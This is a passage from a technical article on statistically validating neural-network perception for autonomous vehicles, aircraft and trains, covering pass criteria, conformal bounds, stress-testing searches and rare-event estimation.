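| 5 | 52,600 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% | over 99.9% |

The team has to choose the row before testing. Suppose it plans for zero violations but will add 8,700 cases and move down a row if it finds one in the first 15,000. A component with a true violation rate of exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴ then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

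If the pass criterion allows violations, the team can no longer claim that every case in the test set stayed within the limit. It can still make a claim about the probability of a violation in operation, which is what a manufacturer needs for a rate target. The team still has to explain each violation, because the count is the same for three unrelated violations as for three at the same kind of junction.

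### A bound for the next case

Conformal prediction approaches the problem from the other side. Instead of fixing a limit and counting violations, testers take the ratios they measured and work out a bound that the next case will probably respect. They sort the n ratios from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank j:

> j = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, bound = r₍ⱼ₎

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the acceptable chance that the next ratio exceeds the bound. With 99 cases and α = 5%, j is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest ratio. If j is larger than n, there are too few cases to set any bound.

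The reasoning assumes that the old cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The next ratio is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is at or below r₍ⱼ₎ with probability at least j/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

The team passes a component if the bound is at most 1. The chance that a component passes and then violates its limit in the next case is at most α. For α = 2 × 10⁻⁴, this takes 4,999 cases with the largest ratio as the bound, compared with 15,000 for a clean pass at 95% confidence. The rule needs fewer cases because its guarantee holds only on average over all the test sets the team might have drawn. In 37% of those sets, the true chance of exceeding the largest ratio is above 2 × 10⁻⁴.

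*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies the method during operation, to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. For each image, the perception network outputs a set of possible positions, which contains the true one with a chosen probability. A filter then allows a steering action only if the action is acceptable for every position in the set. In the study, unsafe states were less likely with this filter than with one that assumed perfect perception.

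The guarantee covers a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. When an aircraft taxis, each steering action affects what the camera sees next, so images collected beforehand with someone else steering may have a different distribution from those the aircraft itself produces. Scarbro and colleagues note that a safety guarantee for the chosen actions would follow easily if the calibration data came from the aircraft's own distribution.

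### Why a slice needs its own count

A conformal bound can hold overall and still fail in every case of a subset. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 approaches take place by day and have ratios below 0.5, while the other 100 take place at night and have ratios above 1. With α = 5%, the bound is the 9,501st smallest ratio, which is below 0.5. Every night approach exceeds it, but the guarantee still holds because these are only 1% of the cases and it allows up to 5%.

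Counting violations has the same problem. In an example from *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024), a network with a 1% error rate meets a 5% tolerance, even though it may fail on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

To fix this in either method, the team can do a separate calculation for each slice, with enough cases in each. If 59 night cases produce no violations, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of such cases are violations. Testing more slices also raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. With 20 slices and a 95% limit for each, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 64% if the slices are independent. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the team needs 99.75% confidence in each, which raises the limit for a slice of n cases with no violations from about 3/n to 6/n.

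Testers often oversample rare conditions and must correct for this when they estimate the overall violation rate. If half of 6,000 test cases are at night, and 30 of the night cases and none of the daytime cases are violations, the raw rate is 0.5%. If only 5% of real encounters happen at night, the estimated rate in operation is 5% of the 1% night rate, or 0.05%.

This correction works only if the cases within a slice are a fair selection. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that most image collections are quota samples, in which someone sets a number for each category and fills it with whatever is easiest to find. For example, five hundred night clips from well-lit city streets would fill the quota for "night" but include no dark country roads.

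### Dependent frames and second attempts

Each of these formulas treats the n cases as independent. With all 208,884 images in SMIRK's verification set counted as cases, a clean pass would seem to limit the violation probability to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Counting the 1,888 simulated runs instead gives a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻³, 110 times weaker.

The truth often lies between these two extremes. If each clip has m frames and the errors of any two frames in it have a correlation of c, the frames are worth roughly

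> n / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

independent cases. For 15,000 frames in clips of 100, a correlation of only 0.1 leaves about 1,400. The formula comes from the theory of averages and is only a rough guide for rare events, so counting clips is safer. Even clips can depend on one another if they share a street, an afternoon or a dirty lens.

Zhao and colleagues mention the view that dependence between successive cases hardly matters when failures are rare, and add that this needs further, preferably conservative, study. The view may be reasonable for separate demands on a shutdown system, but it's hard to accept for consecutive camera frames, given the 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues found in a public recording.

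Reusing the test set also weakens the result. A team that keeps repairing violations and rerunning the set will eventually pass, because it has fitted the component to these cases. The 3/n limit then no longer applies, and no formula gives how strong the remaining evidence is.

The team can avoid this by keeping the final set sealed and learning only whether each version passed or failed. It must also decide beforehand the maximum number of versions it will test. With at most ten attempts, the limit after the first clean pass is 5.3/n instead of 3/n. Once anyone looks at the failing cases, the set becomes development data and the next test needs new cases.

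### Wrong labels and uncertain reference values

A few wrong labels can determine the maximum error over a test set while barely changing the mean. If one label in 1,000 puts the stopped vehicle 10 m too close, a correct estimate for that case looks like a 10 m overestimate, but the mean error rises by only 1 cm. A test of 15,000 cases would then contain about 15 false violations, and a flawless component would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of showing none. For a 90% chance that the set contains no such label, at most about one label in 140,000 can be wrong in this way.

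Testers should recheck the label of every violation, but if they check nothing else, every correction will favour the component. If an annotator and a network both overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, the case never appears in the list of violations. Even if testers check a random sample of 3,000 other cases and find no hidden violations, up to 0.1% of the rest could still be violations, which is five times the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A target this strict calls for checking the whole set, for example against a second sensor.

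Software can do part of this work. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, has developed a tool that checks the labels of rail sensor data for ten typical kinds of error. The programme reports very high precision for eight of the checks. High precision normally means that most of the flagged labels are wrong, which saves annotators time, but it does not measure how many wrong labels the tool misses.

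Even a correct label has limited accuracy. If the reference distance may be off by up to u, the true error can exceed the measured one by u, so the team has to tighten the limit:

> measured error ≤ ε(x) − u

With ε = 3.75 m and u = 0.3 m, a measured overestimate of up to 3.45 m passes, and one above 4.05 m is certainly a violation. A cautious team counts anything in between as a violation unless it can remeasure the distance more accurately.

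The supplier of a reference sensor often gives only a standard deviation. If it is 0.15 m and the errors are Gaussian, a margin of 0.3 m is two standard deviations, and about 2% of the reference values will be off by more than that in the dangerous direction. For 95% confidence that none of 15,000 reference values is off by more than the margin in that direction, the margin has to be about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.68 m. Subtracting this margin from the allowed deviation leaves 3.07 m at 15 m/s. At 16 m/s the allowed deviation is only 0.67 m, so nothing is left, and the team needs a better reference sensor before it can test this case.

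### Whether an image set can ever be large enough

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no set of images, however large, can establish a low failure rate. They cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of 1,200 by 1,200 pixel images a camera could take. Any test set is a tiny, non-random sample of these images.

Let N be the number of possible images, n the number tested and σ² the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image, which is at most 1/4. Let ρ be the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the network's being right about it. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

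> E[ρ²] · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ²

If the set contains half of all possible images (5 × 10¹⁹ for a population of 10²⁰) and ρ is about 0.1, this comes to 1/400. The measured accuracy is then typically off by up to 5 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images.

The figure of half the population is uncertain because it assumes a correlation of 0.1. Social scientists regard that as small, but Goldman and Tsotsos concede that nobody knows what is small for images. A small sample also can't have a correlation that high. Their bound limits ρ² to n/(N − n), which is 10⁻¹¹ for a billion images out of 10²⁰. But using this largest possible value is just as bad for the tester, because the squared error can then be as large as σ², whatever the size of the test set.

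With random selection, 59 clean cases rule out a violation probability of 5%, however many possible images there are. But someone chose the test images, and we can't tell from the images alone how that choice affected the result. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey in which 250,000 people who weren't selected at random provided about as much information as 10 who were. They also cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had collected these in the same way as the old ones.

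The formula for a clean pass can include this effect. If violations are only half as common in the test set as in operation, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. But if the recording cars never drove in heavy snow, the test set contains no violations caused by snow, and no value of n can correct for that.

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that evaluation should concentrate on how a network reaches its decisions, but they accept all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year as a random sample for that hospital, provided that its X-rays change little from year to year. Likewise, a fleet operator that records randomly chosen encounters throughout a year has a fair sample for its own roads, so their conclusion seems too pessimistic for fleet operators. The operator can't use the sample for another city without a further assumption, and Zhao and colleagues call changes in the pattern of use a major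 challenge for every argument from field testing.

### Obstacles in front of a freight train

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board, where a violation is a missed obstacle. The companion risk analysis, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), allows at most 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour.

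No single network comes near this rate, so the design uses three modules with two channels each, one a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train keeps going only if all three modules report a clear track. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. If all the misses are independent, then

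> one module misses: 0.04² = 0.0016
> hazard rate: (2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than required. (Peleska and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module alone, but their own factors multiply to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.) The network test therefore only has to confirm a miss rate of about 4%. They ask for 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which takes 367,702 random images.

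However, they distrust this test. They call the independence of the images the crucial problem, because the network may process obstacles that look different to a person in the same way. They propose sorting images into classes based on how the network processes them. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output along the way. Testers then draw images until every known class has appeared, which is the coupon collector's problem from probability theory.

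No suitable data existed, so the worked example uses invented figures: ten types of obstacle, at most two at a time, and three classes for each kind of mistake. That makes 165 classes of missed obstacle and 165 of false alarm, each with a probability of about 0.00012. On average, it takes 52,617 images to see every class at least once, and in simulations a batch of 90,000 was always enough. If no new class has appeared after five batches, or 450,000 images, Peleska and colleagues conclude that any class still unseen has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The 3/n rule gives a similar bound, 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, on the combined probability of all unseen classes.

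The classes help identify what kinds of mistake a network makes, but they don't solve the selection problem. Their probabilities come from the same image collection, and an obstacle nobody photographed appears in no class. Goldman and Tsotsos raise a similar objection to tests that measure how many of a network's neurons the images activate. They argue that a high score may only mean that the test set has the same gaps as the training set.

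The train would still meet its target if each channel missed 10% of obstacles, according to the hazard-rate formula. A margin of one percentage point would therefore be enough. That takes fewer than 4,000 independent images, so the number of images isn't the main difficulty.

Much more depends on whether the six channels fail independently. If a single kind of obstacle defeats all of them, it must make up no more than 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of all encounters, or about one in 830,000. Ruling out a higher rate would take 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss, or about 3,400 years for a single train with two encounters a day.

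Gleirscher and colleagues propose to establish independence in another way. For each image, they identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's result and test statistically whether the two patterns are related. Finding no relation would be weak evidence of independence, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object on grey ballast. Zhao and colleagues expect the channels not to be independent, since an input that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other.

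Data for such tests are slowly becoming available. In 2023 Peleska and colleagues knew of no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks. *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes training a standard object detector on two public sets of rail images. Peleska and colleagues expect that testers will still have to enlarge real collections with altered or synthetic images. A thousand altered copies of one photograph of a fallen tree may help train a network, but they count as little more than one independent case.

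## Searching for test cases that break the limit

Random test cases rarely include the errors that matter most. If one approach in 20,000 is a violation, a tester needs 20,000 random approaches on average to see one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, where they tested ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. With one prototype, about one in 5,700 of nearly six million simulated encounters brought two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Given the same computing time, random sampling found no such near-collisions, while a directed search found more the longer it ran.

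A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. It needs a scene described by a set of numbers, a score that is lower the closer a run came to a violation, and an optimiser that changes the numbers to lower the score. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Search does the first two, but estimating the probability requires further methods such as importance sampling.

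### One search loop for the braking car

Suppose the developers test the braking car in a simulator that produces camera images. They describe each scene by four parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| distance at which the stopped vehicle comes into view | 35 to 100 m |
| closing speed | 8 to 15 m/s |
| rain | 0 to 10 mm/h |
| height of the sun, straight ahead | 0 to 60° |

The score is the margin ε(x) − error(x), in metres, and a negative margin is a violation. To keep the example simple, the brakes reach 6 m/s² even in rain, so the rain affects only the camera. The loop then runs as follows:

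1. Spread 20 scenes evenly over the four ranges.
2. Simulate each scene and calculate its margin.
3. Keep the ten scenes with the smallest margins.
4. Create 20 new scenes by mixing the parameters of two kept scenes and shifting each value slightly.
5. Return to step 2 until the computing time runs out, and store every violation.

This is a genetic algorithm. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to test an emergency brake, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists other optimisers for the same job, including reinforcement learning, tree search and surrogate models that predict a run's outcome without simulating it.

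With invented results, the best scene of each round could develop like this:

| Round | In view at | Speed | Rain | Sun | Overestimate | Allowed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 m | 13 m/s | 2 mm/h | 24° | 1.4 m | 9.42 m | 8.02 m |
| 3 | 60 m | 14 m/s | 3 mm/h | 17° | 1.9 m | 6.67 m | 4.77 m |
| 5 | 52 m | 15 m/s | 5 mm/h | 12° | 2.9 m | 3.75 m | 0.85 m |
| 8 | 44 m | 15 m/s | 6 mm/h | 7° | 4.9 m | 3.75 m | −1.15 m |

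The search finds a violation within 160 runs. If all violations lie between 40 and 50 m, above 14.5 m/s, between 5 and 7 mm/h of rain and with the sun between 5 and 10° high, that region is 1/5,460 of the search space. Random sampling would take about 5,500 runs on average to hit it once.

The search is faster only because the margin shrinks gradually as the search nears the region where the detector fails. If the detector were flawless right up to the edge of that region, the score would not show whether rain or sun was closer to causing a failure, and the search would find the right weather only by luck. A yes-or-no output causes the same problem, but testers can replace it with a continuous quantity, such as the detector's confidence that it sees a vehicle.

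### A score from temporal logic

Falsification is a search for inputs that make a system break a formally stated requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, which turns a statement about a whole run into one number, its *robustness*:

- "The distance is at least 2 m" has the value distance − 2 at each moment.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "at some time" the largest.
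- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

A positive result means the run meets the requirement, and a negative one means it doesn't. The braking car is required to stay at least 2 m from the other vehicle at all times. With an overestimate of e, it stops 5.75 − e metres away, so the robustness is 3.75 − e. This equals the margin in the search loop, as long as the car stops before contact.

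In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) made falsification practical for a system that contains an image classifier. Searching all possible images is hopeless, so they first find out where the classifier matters:

1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier and record the speeds and distances at which it still crashes.
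2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the region in which only the wrong classifier leads to a crash.
4. Look for images in that region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the full system with those images.

They tested an emergency brake that uses radar up to 30 m and a camera beyond that. They edited a picture of a car on a desert road, changing the car's distance, its position across the road and the brightness. AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. In a run with such a picture, starting at 25 mph from 40 m away, the robustness was −24.6. Robustness here is the smallest distance in the run, so the simulated car went 24.6 m past the point of contact.

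Other misclassifications did no harm. At 28 mph and 50 m, the classifier was wrong but the robustness was still 9.9. A second network missed a car less than 5 m away, where the brake relies on radar anyway. Dreossi and colleagues also took a crash at 27 mph from 45 m and moved the car in the picture to the side of the road. The classifier then recognised the car, and the robustness rose from −23.9 to 9.1. Changing one parameter at a time like this takes little effort and helps test what caused a failure.

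### Looking for likely failures

A search that only lowers the margin tends to find absurd scenes. For example, Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no system could avoid that collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, instead searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and receives a reward:

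> before the end of the run: log p(x | s)
> at the end, after a failure: a fixed bonus
> at the end, without a failure: −d

Here p(x | s) is the probability density of the disturbance x in the current state s, and d measures how far the run stayed from a failure. Adding the logarithms of the densities gives the logarithm of their product, so if the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then to cause it in the most likely way.

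Suppose the braking car's detector misses each frame with probability 0.02, independently of the others. Three misses in a row at the trigger point are enough to cause a violation and have probability 8 × 10⁻⁶. Twenty misses cause a much worse crash but have probability of about 10⁻³⁴. A search for the smallest margin ranks the twenty misses first because the crash is worse, while adaptive stress testing ranks the three first because they are far more likely.

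The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. If each miss instead continues into the next frame with probability 0.9, three misses in a row have a probability of 0.016, about 2,000 times higher, and twenty in a row have a probability of 0.003. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time once the current state is known, so a developer who uses the method for a detector should include the previous frame's result in the state.

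For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues had only compiled software with a hidden internal state, so their search worked by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same point, from which the search can try different seeds. The search used 2,000 simulated runs for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay.

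The method found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some, all three aircraft received the same instruction and kept closing in on each other at the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the method finds real problems. Many of the other failures required manoeuvres that pilots rarely fly.

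### Searching through pixels

Camera images have too many pixels to search for failures by trial and error. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents a way around this problem for a small network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

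The researchers then allowed small changes to each image. Marabou, a program that analyses neural networks mathematically, calculated which changes within a given limit would turn the rudder command furthest to one side. The stress test searched over only the limit and the side, instead of values for all 128 pixels. A run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centreline.

If each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft steadily to the left didn't force it off the taxiway, but the search found that turning it right and then sharply left did. When the researchers replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random changes per image, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m.

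Marabou's pixel patterns won't occur on a real taxiway, but the images showed that the aircraft had crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. Julian and colleagues reran the disturbances from other starting points, and only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. Real taxiways have such gaps, so engineers can test and train for them.

If testers have access to every step from input to score and each step is differentiable, they can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input value. They shift all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the score, bring any that leave the permitted range back into it, and repeat. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, while testing each value of a 1,000 by 600 pixel colour image separately would take 1.8 million runs per step.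 The method fails if the score changes in jumps, as with a brake that is either on or off, and it can get stuck where every small change raises the score.

Gradient search also needs safeguards against meaningless images. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepConcolic, a tool that rejects a new image if it differs too much from a real one. Users can also add filters for inputs that must obey physical rules. Serious failures can occur even under a strict limit on pixel changes. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports changes that left camera images looking nearly identical but made the driving network DiffusionDrive choose a path that leads to a collision.

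### Covering the operating conditions

An optimiser that has found a weakness in low sun may never test snow. Developers can force variety by listing the conditions in the operational design domain and testing combinations of them. Five conditions with four values each, such as weather, light, road surface, vehicle type and traffic density, give 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen scenes can cover all 160 pairs of values, with ten pairs in each scene.

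A failure that always occurs in heavy rain with low sun will show up in one of these scenes. If it occurs only on a particular road surface as well, the chance of finding it falls to one in four, because the 16 scenes contain only a quarter of the 640 combinations of three values. Covering all 640 takes 64 scenes. In the braking example, the failure also depends on distance and speed, so the 16 combinations are best used as starting points for 16 separate searches.

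Coverage can also mean how much of the network the tests activate. DeepConcolic generates images that activate neurons or learned features that earlier tests did not. This makes the tests more varied, but Goldman and Tsotsos object to such measures because tests can activate the whole network and still leave out a condition such as snow.

Testers can also find hard cases with less effort in recorded data. They sort the recordings by the ratio of error to allowed deviation and look for conditions that the worst cases share. Suppose 40 of 100,000 recorded approaches have a ratio above 0.8, and 30 of these took place at dusk on wet roads, which make up only 2% of the recordings. High ratios are then about 150 times as common at dusk on wet roads as elsewhere. If the team compares hundreds of conditions, a few will look bad by chance, so it should confirm the finding on new recordings. This method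 has the advantage that every case really happened, but it can't find a failure that nobody recorded.

### Learning a detector's mistakes

A planner reacts to the object list, so testers can search for harmful errors in the list without producing any images. This requires a perception error model. A simple one adds random noise to each true position and deletes objects at the detector's usual miss rate.

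EMPERROR, the model by Hanselmann and colleagues whose attacks on a planner appeared earlier, learns how a real detector's mistakes depend on the whole scene:

1. The researchers run the detector on recorded scenes that it did not train on, and store its output with the true objects and the road map.
2. One network receives all of this and compresses the detector's mistakes into hidden variables, 32 for each possible detection.
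3. A second network receives only the true scene and the map, and learns which values of the hidden variables are likely there.
4. A decoder turns the true scene, the map and the hidden variables into detections, and training makes these as similar as possible to the real ones.

Once trained, the model needs only the last two networks. It also has 128 slots for detections that match no real object, so it can produce ghosts. Without these slots, it imitated the detector much worse. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the model's precision with that of three real detectors. The difference was 15% to 32% smaller than with the best of the simpler error models.

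The search starts from the most typical hidden values for a scene and follows the gradient for up to 100 steps. Each step moves the planned path closer to another object and is penalised if it makes the errors less likely. The search then pulls back any hidden value that exceeds its limit of one, two or three standard deviations. It makes up to five attempts per scene, each time ignoring the object it targeted before, which helps it find different collisions.

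| Detector | Collisions with real detections | With typical modelled errors | Search within 1 standard deviation | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The planner fails about as often with imitated errors as with real ones, as the first two columns show, which supports the error model. The search mostly affected the car's speed, for example by making it accelerate suddenly while standing in traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner learned to drive straight ahead by default, because cars mostly do so in the training data.

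Even with the widest limit, the search found no collision in about 94% of scenes. The planner may be robust in those scenes, or 100 steps may have been too few. The planner was a simple one built for the study, so the rates matter less than the kind of mistake found. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the objective by hand to look only for collisions. They also note that their model produces boxes, so it can't yet test driving networks that pass internal features to the planner.

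### Generated traffic and whole driving networks

Work in 2025 and 2026 turned to networks that plan a path from camera images. *Challenger* (2025) generates driving videos in which another car behaves dangerously. A manual review of crashes by two such networks, UniAD and SparseDrive, found two common causes: the network predicted the other car's path wrongly, or it predicted the path reasonably well but still planned to drive into the car.

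*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) adds hostile traffic to more than 500 recorded driving segments and generates the camera images in a closed loop. The added vehicles cut in, brake suddenly or merge at speed. UniAD and a similar network, VAD, performed notably worse in this traffic than in normal traffic.

A crash found this way doesn't show which component broke its limit. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and concludes that planning is the bottleneck. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) supports this for UniAD, since nine of sixteen textbook planners drove better than UniAD's own planner with the same perception.

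However, the 95.9% depends on a lenient definition, which counts a vehicle as detected if the network found it at least half the time between 5 and 35 m. With a threshold of 70%, the share falls to 89.3%. The braking car can fail even with a detection rate well above 50%, because three missed frames in a row at the wrong moment are enough. Planning is probably the main weakness, but the figure doesn't show that perception stayed within its allowed deviation. A search for crashes may mostly find planning mistakes, so testers who want violations of a perception limit should use the perception error as the score.

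### Duplicates, implausible scenes and simulator faults

The methods need different inputs and go wrong in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| falsification | a simulator and a continuous score | the most severe failure | repeats one failure in extreme scenes |
| adaptive stress testing | also a probability model of disturbances | the most likely failure | ranks failures wrongly if the model is wrong |
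| gradient search | access to the inside of the model | failures from small changes to many inputs | exploits patterns that no sensor would record |
| combinatorial coverage | a list of conditions | failures tied to a combination | overlooks conditions missing from the list |
| mining | recordings with reference values | weak slices in real data | overlooks anything never recorded |
| edited or generated data | an image editor or generator | failures in scenes nobody recorded | reacts to flaws in the images |
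| perception error model | recorded mistakes of the detector | errors that the planner can't handle | produces errors that the detector wouldn't make |

Duplicates are common because a successful optimiser keeps returning to the same place. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) names this tendency to converge on a single failure as the main drawback of falsification. Lee and colleagues, for example, searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, a comparison that also suits software updates. The search returned 28 near-collisions from only 10 starting situations.

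The number of violations is of little use until someone groups them by cause. If the braking search returns 45 violations, all with low sun and moderate rain, the team has found one weakness. It can then exclude those conditions and search again, or start in conditions that the first search never visited. Sorokin and colleagues discard scenes with identical parameters, which saves computing time but keeps near-copies, so they also compare how much of the range of known failures each method covers.

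Testers can check whether a scene is plausible by comparing its parameters with recorded traffic. They can check a sequence of errors by comparing it with the real detector's errors, as Hanselmann and colleagues did. The starting situation must also be plausible. Lee and colleagues describe a near-collision in which it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their initial positions. Their simulator also left out the early warnings that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results are even rarer than the model predicts.

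As a control for edited or generated images, the team can regenerate a recorded scene without changing anything and run the detector on both versions. If the overestimate rises from 0.3 m on the original to 2 m on the copy, regeneration alone causes large errors, so a violation in an edited scene is weak evidence that the detector would fail in the real one. Staging the scene on a test track is the most convincing check, but it is only possible for some scenes, such as a stopped vehicle in rain.

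A simulator can also show failures that the real car wouldn't have, or miss failures that it would have. Sorokin and colleagues run sample scenes in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, and train a classifier to predict where the two will agree. The search then runs a scene in the fast simulator only if the classifier predicts agreement. They restrict it this way because a false "safe" result from the fast simulator would hide a failure, while a false alarm only wastes time. In tests with two driving systems, the method found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. The count includes only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, so a fault in that simulator would still go unnoticed.

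### Hits and empty searches

A plausible violation refutes the claim that a component always stays within its limit, but it doesn't show how often violations occur. If 45 of the braking car's 160 simulated scenes were violations, that 28% rate would depend on where the optimiser searched, whereas scenes drawn evenly at random would produce one violation in 5,460. The rate in real traffic would differ from both, because it depends on how often cars approach stopped vehicles in rain with the sun that low. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters mean that the search could steer 18 starting situations into a failure, not that 18% of encounters end in one.

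A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that in the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the algorithm failed to find one. A tester can at least measure how much of the space the search visited. If each of the braking car's four parameters is divided into ten intervals, there are 10,000 cells, and 160 runs reach at most 1.6% of them. Even 10,000 runs, one at a random point in each cell, would have up to a 16% chance of missing the example's region of violations.

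The team can also test the search by planting faults. One engineer makes the simulated detector overestimate distances in a small, randomly chosen region of the parameter space, and a colleague who doesn't know the region runs the search. If the search finds 20 of 20 such faults, the team can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that size and shape. The planted errors should increase towards the centre of the region as gradually as real errors do, because a fault with sharp edges leaves no slope in the error for the optimiser to follow.

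## Estimating the probability of errors too rare to observe

A search can show that a violation is possible, but a rate target also requires its probability. The direct way to estimate this is plain sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. Testers draw N scenes in the proportions of real operation, simulate them and divide the number of violations by N. If the true violation probability is p, the typical relative error of the result is

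> √((1 − p) / (N · p))

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. At 10 s per run, 10⁸ runs take 32 years on one computer or 12 days on a thousand, and the team has to repeat them after each change to the software. Three million error-free runs would rule out a probability above 10⁻⁶, but they wouldn't show whether the true value is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹⁰.

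Importance sampling and splitting are two families of methods that reduce the computation needed to estimate such small probabilities. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces both back to the 1950s.

### Provoking violations and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws scenes from an altered distribution in which violations are common, then corrects for the alteration. Let f(x) be the probability density of scene x in real operation and g(x) its density in the altered distribution. The estimate is

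> p̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the violations, where w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

The weight w(x) is small for a scene that the altered distribution produces much more often than real traffic does.

In the stress-testing example, the braking car's detector independently missed each frame with probability 0.02, and three misses at the trigger point caused a violation, so the probability of a violation was 8 × 10⁻⁶. If a tester raises the miss probability in those three frames to 0.5, one run in eight is a violation on average. Each violation is then weighted by (0.02/0.5)³ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ to correct for the change, and an eighth of that weight is the original probability, 8 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs, the relative error of the estimate is about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to reach the same relative error.

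The best altered distribution sets the probability of a miss to 1 for those three frames and leaves it at 0.02 for all others. Every run is then a violation with a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁶, so a single run gives the exact answer. In general, the ideal is the real distribution restricted to violations. The tester can't write it down in advance because its density includes the very probability being estimated.

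### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in stages:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the miss probability at each distance, and start with the real values.
2. Simulate a batch of scenes and sort them by margin.
3. Keep the most dangerous 10%, or all the violations once they make up more than 10%.
4. Weight each kept scene by f(x)/g(x) and fit the family to the weighted scenes.
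5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the kept scenes are all violations, then draw a fresh batch and calculate the estimate from it.

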